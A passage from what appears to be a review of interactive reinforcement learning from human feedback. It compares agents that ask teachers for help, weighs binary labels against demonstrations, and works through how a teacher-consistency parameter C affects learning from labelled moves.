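SPARQ needed half as many questions as an agent that always asked, but it did no better than one that asked at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute the tie with random asking to the simplicity of the task, and the details support this explanation. The agent observes the cube's position and chooses a position for the gripper, so the right choice is nearly the same as the observation. An agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, which suggests that most attempts took one or two steps and left little room to choose when to ask.

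Both studies therefore support asking fewer questions, but only Erskine and colleagues show that the choice of question matters, and mainly in tasks where a few decisions determine the outcome. Their teachers were also programs. A person might find questions about close decisions hardest to answer, which would lower C for the moves the agent asks about.

### Would demonstrations serve better?

A reviewer of the 2013 paper would have preferred demonstrations to labels, and was probably right about the simulated teacher in those experiments. That teacher had the correct action for every state, and the label "wrong" leaves out most of that information. People also seem to like giving more direct help, since the participants in *Newtonian Action Advice* preferred telling the agent what to do.

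The case for labels is stronger when the teacher can't perform the task well. Knox and Stone mention robots with too many joints for a simple set of controls, and helicopters, which only experts can fly. Someone who can't fly a helicopter may still see that it is tilting too far. The Bowling players who trained agents to outscore them are a real example, although they used TAMER. Their own games would have been worse examples to copy than the play they approved of.

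Compounding errors are a weaker argument against the reviewer's proposal. An agent that only copies demonstrations can get lost after its first mistake, but the reviewer's agent would keep learning from reward, so it could practise recovering.

Griffith and colleagues suggest breaking a demonstration up into labels, but this works poorly if the agent gives these labels the same weight as any others. With C = 0.8 and no other evidence, one "correct" label gives a move a probability of 0.57, so the agent would have only a 0.4% chance of repeating a ten-move demonstration from start to finish. With C = 0.99, the chance is 74%. A skilled player's demonstration therefore needs a higher value of C than the same person's remarks.

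A teacher who can perform the task could begin with a few demonstrations and then label only the moves that still go wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained their robots in a similar order, with 10 to 20 demonstrations followed by takeovers. If the teacher can't perform the task, or joins when the agent is already competent, labels may be the most useful help they can give.
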